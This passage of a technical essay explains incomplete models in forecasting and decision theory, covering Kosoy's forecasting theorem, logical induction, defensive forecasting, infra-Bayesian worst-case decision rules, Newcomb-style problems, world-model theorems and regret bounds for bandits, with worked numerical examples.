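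Bets on distant observations can stay open for a long time. A gambler that placed a new one at every step might have thousands open at once and run through its budget before any of them was settled. Kosoy's gamblers therefore place a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals of their earlier bets differ by at most 1. Once the amounts at risk have become small enough, this condition always holds and the gamblers check every later forecast, so the restriction leaves no permanent gap in the guarantee.

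### What the forecasts converge to

The main result, Theorem 1 of *Forecasting using incomplete models*, covers any countable class of incomplete models. There is a single forecaster such that, if the true environment satisfies a model M in the class, then with probability 1

d_n(F_n, M_n) → 0.

Here F_n is the forecast after n observations, M_n is the model conditioned on those observations, and d_n is a distance measure that may change with n. The proof gives each model gamblers with tolerances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so no positive distance can persist. If the environment satisfies several models in the class, the forecasts converge to each of them.

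The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. To compare two distributions μ and ν, we take the expected value of some function f under each and find the largest difference,

d(μ, ν) = max (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]),

over all functions whose greatest absolute value and steepness add up to at most 1. The steepness of f is the largest ratio between the change in f from one sequence to another and the distance between the two sequences. We can say, for instance, that two sequences are 2^−m apart if they first differ at position m. A function that passes this test can't depend much on the distant future.

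With that choice, the theorem would be trivial. After 20 observations, every forecast puts all its probability on sequences that share their first 20 bits, and any two such sequences are at most 2^−20 apart. Even a forecaster certain that the next copy will fail would be within about a millionth of the copying model, and it would get closer with every observation. Kosoy therefore rescales the distances at each step. After n observations, two sequences that first differ at position m ≥ n are 2^(n−m) apart, so a difference in the next observation counts as 1, one in the observation after that as 1/2, and one ten places after the next observation as about 1/1000.

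The theorem implies that the forecast probability that a copied bit matches its original tends to 1, whether the copy is the next one, the tenth or the thousandth from now. This includes copies of bits that the forecaster hasn't seen and may be unable to predict. If we needed forecasts to become reliable further ahead, we could make the distances halve once every 1,000 places instead of at every place. Kosoy notes that the forecaster depends on this choice.

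This convergence is still weaker than merging of opinions, which also covers events that depend on the entire future. Suppose that after n observations, a forecaster expects each future copy to fail independently with probability 1/n. Its rescaled distance from the copying model is at most 4/(3n), so it converges in the theorem's sense. After 10,000 observations, it gives a probability of about 0.99 to the next 100 copies all succeeding, but only about 0.37 to the next 10,000 all succeeding, and 0 to every future copy succeeding. Every distribution in the model gives that last event probability 1, so the total variation distance stays at 1.

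Vovk illustrates the same distinction in *Predictions as statements and decisions* with distributions that each put all their probability on one point. If the points approach a limit without reaching it, the distributions converge in the weaker sense but not in total variation. The market can't ensure convergence in total variation because its bets have to be continuous. A continuous payout is almost settled after finitely many observations, but a bet that the copying will never fail could still lose after any number of them.

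### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted the market from work on a different problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

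In this market, a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to that sentence. A slow process publishes new theorems every day. The traders are all the betting strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting only the outcomes that the published theorems leave open. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

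For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day. Once the theorem was published, every further purchase would be certain to gain 50 cents. A trader can also exploit prices without holding a share in a provable sentence. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but don't prove A or B individually, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, because at least one sentence must be true.

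The same kind of argument shows that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making more than 20 cents each time, with no limit on the total profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory and the one Kosoy cites, informally states the general idea that if some efficient method could identify a pattern that the prices did not reflect, a trader could use that method to exploit the market. Kosoy's theorem is a formal version of this idea for sequences, in which the pattern is an incomplete model.

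Some of what a logical inductor learns looks much like an incomplete model. For example, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor learns this even when it can't yet work out the outputs. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. It also handles sentences that refer to their own price, such as one that is true if its price on a given day is below 80 cents. As the inductor processes more sentences of this form, their prices converge to 80 cents and stay so close that traders can't tell which side of 80 cents a price will fall on.

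Garrabrant and colleagues also use a fixed-point theorem to find their prices, but they don't need an exact fixed point. On day n, the algorithm searches through all finite lists of prices until it finds one that limits the combined trader's profit that day to 2^−n dollars, so the trader's total profit never exceeds $1. Each check takes a finite amount of work, so a program can compute a logical inductor. Kosoy uses exact fixed points in a space of distributions over infinite sequences, and a selection theorem to make the forecasts depend on the observations in a well-behaved way. Neither theorem provides a procedure for finding the forecast, but Kosoy's approach allows observations that are random and take values in a continuous range. Logical induction wasn't designed for either.

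### Defensive forecasting

The older method of defensive forecasting covers less but is easy to run. When the next observation is a single bit, the forecaster only has to find a price at which S(p) is zero. Vovk and colleagues tried this with gamblers that look for biased forecasts. In simplified form, the combined gambler buys

S(p) = Σ K(p, p_i)·(y_i − p_i)

shares, where p_i and y_i are the earlier forecasts and bits, and K(p, p_i) is larger the closer p_i is to p. So if the bits came out as 1 more often than predicted when the forecasts were close to p, the gambler buys at p.

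A program can find the zero by bisection. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and computes S at the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if S is positive and the lower half otherwise, then repeats. Ten repetitions narrow the interval to less than a thousandth. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which are roughly the frequency of 1s so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. During the next 1,000 ones, they rose again but paused near 0.5, as if the random bits might have returned.

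These experiments involve only bits, but *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the approach to observations with more than two possible values. The underlying idea is older. Vovk describes a lemma that Levin proved in 1976 about tests that score each sequence for a given forecast, where a high score counts against the forecast. Suppose every forecast's average score, calculated using its own probabilities, is at most 1. Then for some forecast, every sequence scores at most 1, so no outcome can discredit that forecast. Levin's ideal forecasts are not computable.

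A forecaster that defends itself against gamblers makes good forecasts only if the gamblers are good. Vovk and colleagues show this with gamblers that check only whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. The forecaster can satisfy them by announcing 1 whenever there have been more 1s than it forecast and 0 whenever there have been fewer. These forecasts are useless, even though the number of 1s never differs from their sum by more than 1.

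Calibration is a stricter test, but it is not sufficient. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the bits are 1s when it forecasts 0.7. If the even-numbered bits in the copied-bit sequence are fair tosses, a forecaster that always announces 1/2 is calibrated but misses the copying. To detect the pattern, a gambler needs to consider the previous bit and whether the position is odd, and the method allows bets to depend on such information.

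Kosoy's forecaster has the same limitation. If the copying model is the only one in the class, the forecaster can assign any probabilities to the even-numbered bits.

The continuity requirement is less restrictive if the forecaster can randomise. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised version of the method from the continuous one by averaging the gambler's bets over nearby forecasts. For example, suppose a gambler buys below 1/2 and sells at or above it, and the forecaster picks its announcement at random from a narrow range around p. The gambler's average bet then changes smoothly with p, even though each actual bet jumps at 1/2. At some p the gambler buys and sells equally often, and the forecaster is safe on average. Neither the gambler nor the bits may depend on the random choice before the forecaster announces it. Reflective oracles also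 avoid paradoxes by randomising.

### No rate, no efficient algorithm and no actions

In the copied-bit example, we could count the bad forecasts because the copying gambler never loses when its model is true. Theorem 1 doesn't give such a count. Its proof shows that the total amount each gambler risks is finite, but doesn't show how large that total is, and it depends partly on chance. The forecasts converge eventually, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations a learner needs before it can rely on them.

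Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecaster needs. The search that logical induction uses might approximate the forecaster, but it is too slow to be practical. With only 100 sentences and ten possible prices for each, there are 10^100 lists of prices to consider. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their logical induction algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, with poor bounds on how fast it converges.

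MIRI, the research institute that supported the work, wrote in its blog announcement, *New paper*, that incomplete models allow an agent to make predictions about environments at least as complex as the agent. The theorem supports this in one sense, since it puts no limit on the environment's complexity and even allows the environment to react to the forecasts. But it doesn't show that an agent with limited computing power could produce those forecasts, so an agent that can't run a complete model of its world might not be able to run this forecaster either.

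Finally, the forecaster makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. The betting argument doesn't carry over easily to an agent that does, because a gambler can profit from a bad forecast only if the bet is eventually settled. A bet on what would have happened after an action the agent didn't take is never settled.

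## Choosing actions when the model leaves things open

A forecaster may assign any probabilities to the bits its models leave open. An agent must also choose an action at those steps, and its action can change what it observes next. For an agent, an incomplete model is a set of environments, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy has an expected payoff in each environment, so the model gives a range of expected payoffs for each policy. To choose between policies, the agent needs a rule for comparing these ranges.

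### The worst-case rule

Infra-Bayesianism compares policies by the bottom of the range. The worst-case value of a policy π under a model M is

V(π, M) = min E[payoff of π in e],

where the minimum runs over the environments e in M. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. If we think of the set as a committee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, each policy gets the score that its most pessimistic member gives it.

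*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy posted under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, describes an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. If the model is true, the agent's expected payoff is at least V(π, M), and it is higher if nothing in the world is working against the agent. A rule that used the top of the range would give no such guarantee, because the best environment in the set might not be the real one.

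An agent usually has several incomplete models with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

w₁·V(π, M₁) + w₂·V(π, M₂) + …

Kosoy told Filan that we can also merge the models into a single set. We pick one member from each model, average them using the prior weights, and collect the averages for every possible choice. The worst case over this merged set equals the weighted sum of the models' worst cases. If every model has only one member, the rule becomes the ordinary Bayesian rule of maximising expected payoff.

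Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard justification in 1989. They listed axioms for a person's preferences between uncertain options, and proved that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some convex set of distributions. Most of the axioms also hold for ordinary expected utility. Two of them set the rule apart:

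- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is preferable. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any third option, including an uncertain one.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, shows how the second axiom works. A bet that pays $1 on blue has a worst-case value of $0, because there may be no blue marbles, and the same is true of yellow. But if we toss a fair coin to choose between these two bets, the chance of winning is half of 60/90, or 1/3, however many of the 60 marbles are blue. The mixture is therefore worth $0.33. The rule also produces both common preferences about the urn. A bet on red is worth $0.33 and a bet on blue is worth $0, while a bet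 on "not red" is worth $0.67 and a bet on "not blue" is worth $0.33.

The axioms don't determine which set of distributions a person should use. A set that is too small can leave out the true distribution, and one that is too large can make every policy look equally bad.

### A betting game on the copied bits

Suppose an agent watches the copied-bit sequence and may guess each bit before it arrives. A right guess scores 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing scores 0. Using the incomplete copying model, the agent can pass on every even-numbered bit and guess that every odd-numbered bit repeats the one before it. This earns exactly 1 point per pair, or 0.5 per step, in every environment the model allows.

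No policy has a higher worst-case value. If a policy sometimes guesses an even-numbered bit, the model includes an environment in which that guess is wrong. A policy that guesses every even-numbered bit could lose a point on each one and win a point on each copy, so its worst-case value is 0.

An agent with a false complete model can end up there. Suppose it thinks that each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.51. It guesses 1 because it expects to gain 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 points. If the bits come from a device like the one in the second section, which here outputs the opposite of the agent's guess, the agent loses all of these bets. Over 10,000 bits it earns 0 points, while the agent that passes earns 5,000. Revising the estimate doesn't help, just as it didn't help Bob in his bets against Omega.

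The agent could toss a coin to decide its guesses. If the device can't predict the coin, the guesses break even on average, which is no better than passing. Diffractor and Vanessa don't let an agent assume that its coin is fair and unpredictable. In their theory all policies are deterministic, and an agent can randomise only by using a random number generator that is part of the environment. This generator may be biased, or the opponent may be able to read it. If the model leaves that open, guessing by coin toss also has a worst-case value of 0.

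Passing forever would be a waste if the even-numbered bits were easy to predict. The agent can find this out if it has a more specific model in its class. Let this be the zeros model, in which the copying holds and every even-numbered bit is 0, and give it prior weight w. The incomplete copying model has the remaining weight. Now consider a policy that guesses 0 at each even-numbered bit until it makes a mistake, and then passes on all later ones. Over 100 bits it earns 100 points under the zeros model. Under the copying model its worst case is a mistake on the very first bit, which leaves it with 50 − 1 = 49 points. Its overall score is therefore

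100·w + 49·(1 − w) = 49 + 51·w,

against 50 for the policy that always passes. Trying the guess is better if w is greater than 1/51, or about 2%. So an agent that follows the worst-case rule will still take a small risk to test a promising pattern.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent can choose a whole policy at the start and follow it without reconsidering. Kosoy says this works with sets of distributions, but it requires the agent to plan for every history in advance. It would be more convenient to update the model after each observation and plan only for what might still happen. The new plan should then agree with the old one, a property decision theorists call dynamic consistency.

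Bayesian agents have this property because expected payoff is a sum over the possible observations, so the best overall plan combines the best plan for each observation. Worst-case payoff doesn't split up this way, because the environment that is worst for the whole plan may not be the worst after a particular observation.

Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to illustrate the problem. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The agent's model contains two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which is real.

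| Coin and answer | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" instead, it expects 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is the better plan because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

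Now the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" earned an extra 0.01 in both environments, the agent would say "heads". But a policy of doing so has a worst-case value of only 0.255, about half that of the original plan.

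The separate update discards what each environment would have paid if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by attaching two numbers to each environment after an observation:

1. The weight is the probability that the environment gave to the observation. Here it is 0.5 for both.
2. The off-branch value is the part of the expected payoff that comes from observations that didn't happen. Here it is 0.5·1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

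The agent now scores an action in each environment as

weight · (expected payoff from here on) + off-branch value,

and chooses the action with the highest worst-case score. Saying "heads" scores 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. These are the numbers from the original plan, so the agent says "tails" as intended.

The weight matters when the observation was more likely in some environments than in others. If heads had a probability of only 2% in REVERSE HEADS, the choice of answer after heads would change the expected payoff there by just 0.02.

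This way of updating makes beliefs depend on the agent's payoffs and on what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the agent had foolishly committed itself to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The off-branch value of COPY would then be 0 instead of 0.5. After the coin lands heads, the worst-case score would be 0 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", so the right answer would be "heads". Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent that updates this way can't work out what to believe before considering what it wants.

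The thought experiment called counterfactual mugging puts more money at stake. Omega, the predictor from earlier sections, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy calculated the value of being an agent that pays:

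0.5·$1,000,000 − 0.5·$100 = $499,950.

An agent that refuses gets nothing however the coin lands. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings no reward, so an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse, even though before the toss it would gladly have signed a contract to pay.

With the off-branch value, the agent still counts the $500,000 it would expect from tails if Omega predicts that it pays. Someone who has already seen heads might object that they can no longer get this money. The update rule ensures that the agent carries out the policy it would have chosen before the toss, but this doesn't refute the objection. The agent also needs a way to represent the link between its policy and Omega's prediction, a difficulty that Newcomb's problem raises in a simpler form.

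### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor called Omega has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. An agent that can't simulate Omega can treat the prediction as an unknown part of the environment and have Knightian uncertainty about it. The possible payoffs are then as follows.

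| Omega's prediction | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If the agent applies the worst-case rule to this table, it takes both boxes, because the worst case is $1,000 for taking both and $0 for taking one. The table leaves out the fact that Omega predicts correctly. An ordinary environment cannot directly include this fact, because it responds to the agent's actions, not the agent's policy.

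Diffractor and Vanessa include this fact with what they call the Nirvana trick. In their model, the agent gets an infinite reward whenever its action contradicts Omega's prediction. This never conflicts with what the agent observes, because Omega is never wrong. Since the reward is infinite, a failed prediction can't be the worst case. The worst case in the table is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

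Kosoy found a more natural way to describe the infinite reward, which otherwise looks arbitrary. The model can treat a failed prediction as a contradiction, which leaves no possible next states. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an event the model calls impossible gets infinite reward. The trick requires deterministic policies. If an agent took one box with probability 0.999, either prediction would have some chance of failing, so the expected reward would be infinite whatever Omega predicted.

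The same model solves counterfactual mugging. If the agent's policy is to pay, a prediction that it would refuse has a 50% chance of failing, which makes the expected reward infinite, so the worst case is a correct prediction, with an expected reward of $499,950. If the policy is to refuse, the worst case is also a correct prediction, with an expected reward of $0.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version without infinite rewards. Payoffs become losses between 0 and 1, and a branch in which the prediction fails contributes no loss. In its version of counterfactual mugging, winning the $10,000 prize counts as a loss of 0, paying $100 as a loss of 1, and no change as a loss of about 0.99. Refusing then has a worst-case loss of 0.99. Paying has a loss of 0.5 if Omega predicts correctly and 0.495 if it doesn't, because the heads branch, which has probability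 one half, then contributes no loss. A correct prediction is therefore still the worst case for paying, by a small margin.

In Newcomb's problem this approach gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, but the two disagree about a problem called XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict the agent, and who knows whether there are termites, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

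- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent won't pay.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying after a letter arrives, because paying is then evidence that the house has no termites. But the agent's policy doesn't affect whether the house has termites. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever there are no termites, so its expected cost is 0.99·$1,000 + 0.01·$1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses has an expected cost of $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, so it refuses.

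These solutions show that each problem has a suitable model and that an agent using it will choose well. They don't show how an agent would come up with the model. If the agent plays the same game many times and its hypothesis class includes the model, it must eventually take one box to have low regret. This isn't guaranteed if the class lacks such a model.

### Predictions that are never tested

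Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so gets $1,000,000. Now consider this environment:

1. Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one full.
2. Omega therefore leaves the large box empty.
3. The agent sees the empty box, so its plan for a full box never comes into play.

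The model allows this environment, even though Omega is supposed to be infallible, because nothing contradicts the prediction. Whatever the agent would do with a full box, its worst case is an empty box, where the best it can do is take both boxes for $1,000. The rule therefore makes the agent indifferent about what to do with a full box, so it may miss the million.

No trouble arises in the version where Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The agent can plan to take one box if the large one is empty and both if it is full. Showing this agent an empty box would immediately refute the prediction, so Omega has to fill the box, and the agent gets $1,001,000.

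Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* says a problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that any policy leading only to histories in which every action agrees with π* is also optimal. In the full-box problem, the policy "take both if the large box is empty, and only the large box if it is full" earns $1,000,000. A policy of always taking both boxes leads to an empty box and earns $1,000, even though its actions in that case agree with the first policy. The condition fails because the two policies differ only when the large box is full, which never happens under the policy of always taking both.

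By a theorem in the same work, if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, then the agent's best worst-case loss over many repetitions approaches the best loss that any policy could achieve in the original problem. Kosoy suggested to Filan that the condition might be a reasonable standard of fairness: an environment may punish an agent for what it would do in a situation only if that situation has a nonzero probability of occurring. She wasn't sure this was good enough.

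A little noise also removes the problem. If Omega fills the large box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both, a false prediction has a 1% chance of being exposed in each round. The chance that it goes undetected for 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Over enough rounds, the agent's best policy is to take only the large box when it is full, though in a single round it still has no reason to do so.

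If Omega doesn't supply the noise, the agent can occasionally take an action it didn't intend. Learning agents often do this anyway to explore. Kosoy considered both this solution and an alternative somewhat hacky. The alternative gives impossible situations infinitely small probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Some disaster is always possible, so it may seem that an agent that plans for the worst would be paralysed. The prior weights prevent this if the agent can't do anything about the disaster. Suppose it gives 95% of its weight to the incomplete copying model and 5% to a model in which anything can happen, including a meteor strike that leaves it with −1,000 points whatever it does. Over 100 bits of the betting game, its two main options have these scores:

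- Passing and copying: 0.95·50 + 0.05·(−1,000) = −2.5.
- Guessing every bit: 0.95·0 + 0.05·(−1,000) = −50.

The meteor subtracts 50 points from both scores, so it doesn't change which is higher. If every policy has the same worst-case value under a model, that model doesn't affect the decision. The agent therefore plays the game as if the copying model were certain.

But suppose the agent has only one model, in which the copying holds unless a meteor strikes and the meteor's probability is left open. Every policy then has a worst-case value of −1,000, so the rule no longer ranks good guesses above bad ones. If calling its friends to say goodbye would raise the disaster's value to −999, the agent would call them even if that meant giving up all 50 points from the game. In the previous case, the same call would be worth only 0.05 points.

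So the agent's behaviour depends on whether it expresses its doubt as a prior weight or leaves it open within a model, and the worst-case rule doesn't determine which to use. This part of the objection still holds, because if a designer includes a possible disaster in every model, the agent will choose its actions based almost entirely on that disaster.

The rule can also make the agent pass up profitable bets. Suppose the agent's only model allows each bit to be 1 with any probability from 0.4 to 0.9. Guessing 1 has an expected payoff of 2·0.4 − 1 = −0.2 at the bottom of this range, so the agent passes. If the true probability is 0.65, it gives up an average of 0.3 points per bit, or 300 points over 1,000 bits. It will pass forever unless its class also contains a more specific model, such as one in which the probability is at least 0.6, with enough weight to make a trial worthwhile. With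 such a model, it would recover most of the lost points.

One alternative is to choose the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. At a probability of 0.9, an agent that passes earns 0.8 points less than it could have. An agent that guesses 1 falls short by at most 0.4 points. This happens at a probability of 0.4, where it loses 0.2 points but could have gained 0.2 by guessing 0. An agent following this rule therefore guesses 1. Joe Halpern and Samantha Leung developed a version of the rule with weighted distributions. A reply in the discussion of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* argues that minimising the greatest regret works poorly for learning agents, especially when their actions have lasting effects.

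### How much of the world an agent has to model

The agent in the betting game earns 0.5 points per step without knowing anything about half the bits. Researchers who build agents also use partial models, which they call world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. It also notes that the term covers several things, including learned simulators and video-generation models.

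Christopher Grimm and colleagues made one version of this idea precise in 2020. Their definition starts with a chosen set of policies and a set of value functions, which estimate future reward from each state. Two models are value-equivalent if, for every policy and value function in those sets, both give the same result for the expected reward of the next step plus the estimated value of the state that follows. An agent can then use a simple model in place of the real environment, even if the model is wrong about everything that doesn't affect these calculations.

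In the betting game, a model in which every even-numbered bit is 0 correctly predicts the payoff of any policy that passes on those bits. But this false model also predicts 1 point per step for guessing 0 on them, when the real payoff may be 0, so an agent that trusted the model would choose that policy. The incomplete copying model instead gives a lower bound on the payoff of every policy, including those that guess the even-numbered bits. Adding more policies and value functions to the sets makes value equivalence a stricter requirement, and if the sets contain all of them, only a model with the same rewards and transition probabilities as the real environment meets it.

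Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent capable of enough different tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and follows a deterministic policy for that goal. A goal can offer a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal whose sequences have at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

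The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know the probability P that pressing a certain button opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It does a first, and then the door opens at most k times in the next 100 presses.
- It does b first, and then the door opens more than k times in the next 100 presses.

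A perfectly competent agent starts with whichever action belongs to the more likely outcome. If k is small it does b, and if k is large it does a. If it switches when k is about 30, then P is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete table of the environment's transition probabilities. The error in each entry is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 1/2 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

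The theorem requires much less of agents with limited abilities. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at goals concerning the very next state, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent may also know little about how likely rare events are. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, or six times P.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below 1/2, and to environments whose states the agent can't fully observe. The states might all look the same to the agent, but the goals in this theorem still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can succeed only if it somehow knows the hidden probabilities, even if it never finds out whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer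 only to observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world.

This is consistent with using incomplete models, because the theorem assumes competence at a much wider range of goals. Suppose the even-numbered bits in the betting game are independent tosses of a biased coin. An agent with only the incomplete copying model earns 0.5 points per step without knowing the bias. But it would have no basis for choosing between "at most 60 of the next 100 even-numbered bits will be 1" and "more than 60 will be", so it isn't competent in the theorem's sense. Its choices about the odd-numbered bits would still show that it expects them to be copies, so the method of Richens and colleagues would recover the part of the world that the agent models.

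If the even-numbered bits follow no fixed rule, the environment doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues say that an agent's success at long tasks in general can't be guaranteed where it can't feasibly learn how the world works. An incomplete model can still guarantee a payoff on tasks that depend only on the pattern it describes.

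## How much an agent gains and how fast it learns

In the betting game on the copied bits, an agent that knows the incomplete copying model can earn 1 point per pair, whatever the even-numbered bits do. An agent that has to find out which models are true earns less while it learns. Regret measures this shortfall. Let V be the highest expected payoff per round that any action guarantees if a model M is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret against M after T rounds as

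regret = T·V − (expected total payoff),

taken in whichever environment makes it largest among those that M allows. If the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the agent earns at least 10,000·V − 100 in every one of these environments.

A more specific model never has a lower V, and often has a higher one, because the minimum is over fewer environments. When the copied-bit sequence is all zeros, the zeros model from the last section is also true and guarantees 2 points per pair. An agent that always passes on the even-numbered bits earns 5,000 points over 5,000 pairs, so its regret is zero against the copying model but 5,000 against the zeros model.

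The policy from the last section that guesses 0 at the even-numbered bits until its first mistake has a regret of at most 1 against either model, since it can lose a point only through that one mistake. More generally, Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret against every model in its class earns at least about as much as the highest standard that any true model sets.

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret after T rounds, against every model in the class, below a constant times T^p for some p less than 1. The average regret per round therefore approaches zero. If the regret is √T, for example, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. David Matolcsi's essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a looser definition for agents that value early payoffs more than late ones. It requires only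 that the average regret approach zero, however slowly, as the agent becomes more patient. By that definition, an infinite list of models is learnable whenever every finite part of it is.

### A bandit with two buttons

A bandit is a decision problem in which no action changes what later actions can earn. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the version with incomplete models, each action has a convex set of distributions over outcomes. Murphy, the imaginary opponent from the last section, picks one of these distributions in every round and may base the choice on the whole history.

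Suppose there are two buttons, and each press pays $1 or nothing. In one model, button A pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and button B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. In the other model, the two ranges are swapped. The agent doesn't know which model is true, but V is $0.50 in both.

If the probabilities never changed, the agent could press each button 100 times and then stay with the one that had paid more. Murphy can exploit this plan. Suppose the first model is true, and A pays with probability 0.9 during the test and 0.4 afterwards. The agent chooses A, and over 10,000 rounds it expects

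90 + 50 + 0.4·9,800 = $4,060,

which is $940 less than the standard. The regret keeps growing by $0.10 a round.

Matolcsi's essay proves that a simple rule avoids this. The agent presses the button with the best average so far, and occasionally tries the other one. After the test, A has paid about $90 in 100 presses. When A's probability of paying drops to 0.4, its average falls to $0.50 after 400 more presses, and the agent moves to B. By then A has paid about $90 + $160 = $250 in 500 presses, which is the amount the standard requires, because Murphy could only mislead the agent by letting A pay well at first.

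The agent still needs occasional trials in case early bad luck made the better button look worse. Trying A in 1% of the 10,000 rounds costs about $10, and the agent can make the trials rarer over time so that their average cost per round approaches zero.

Ordinary learning theory already provides this guarantee when there are few actions. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, compete with the best single action in hindsight, and the action that guarantees V must earn at least about T·V over T rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reports that the best possible regret, or shortfall from the best single action, is of order √(kT) for such algorithms with k actions. For two buttons and 10,000 rounds, that is about $140, up to a constant factor. With a million actions it would be $100,000, more than the $10,000 the agent could earn in 10,000 rounds at $1 each.

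### Traps

A mistake in a bandit loses the agent one round's reward. A trap is an action with irreversible results, so one mistake can lose the agent all the reward that follows. In the heaven and hell example from the first section, suppose heaven gives 1 point per round and hell gives none. Going left leads to heaven in one environment and to hell in its mirror image.

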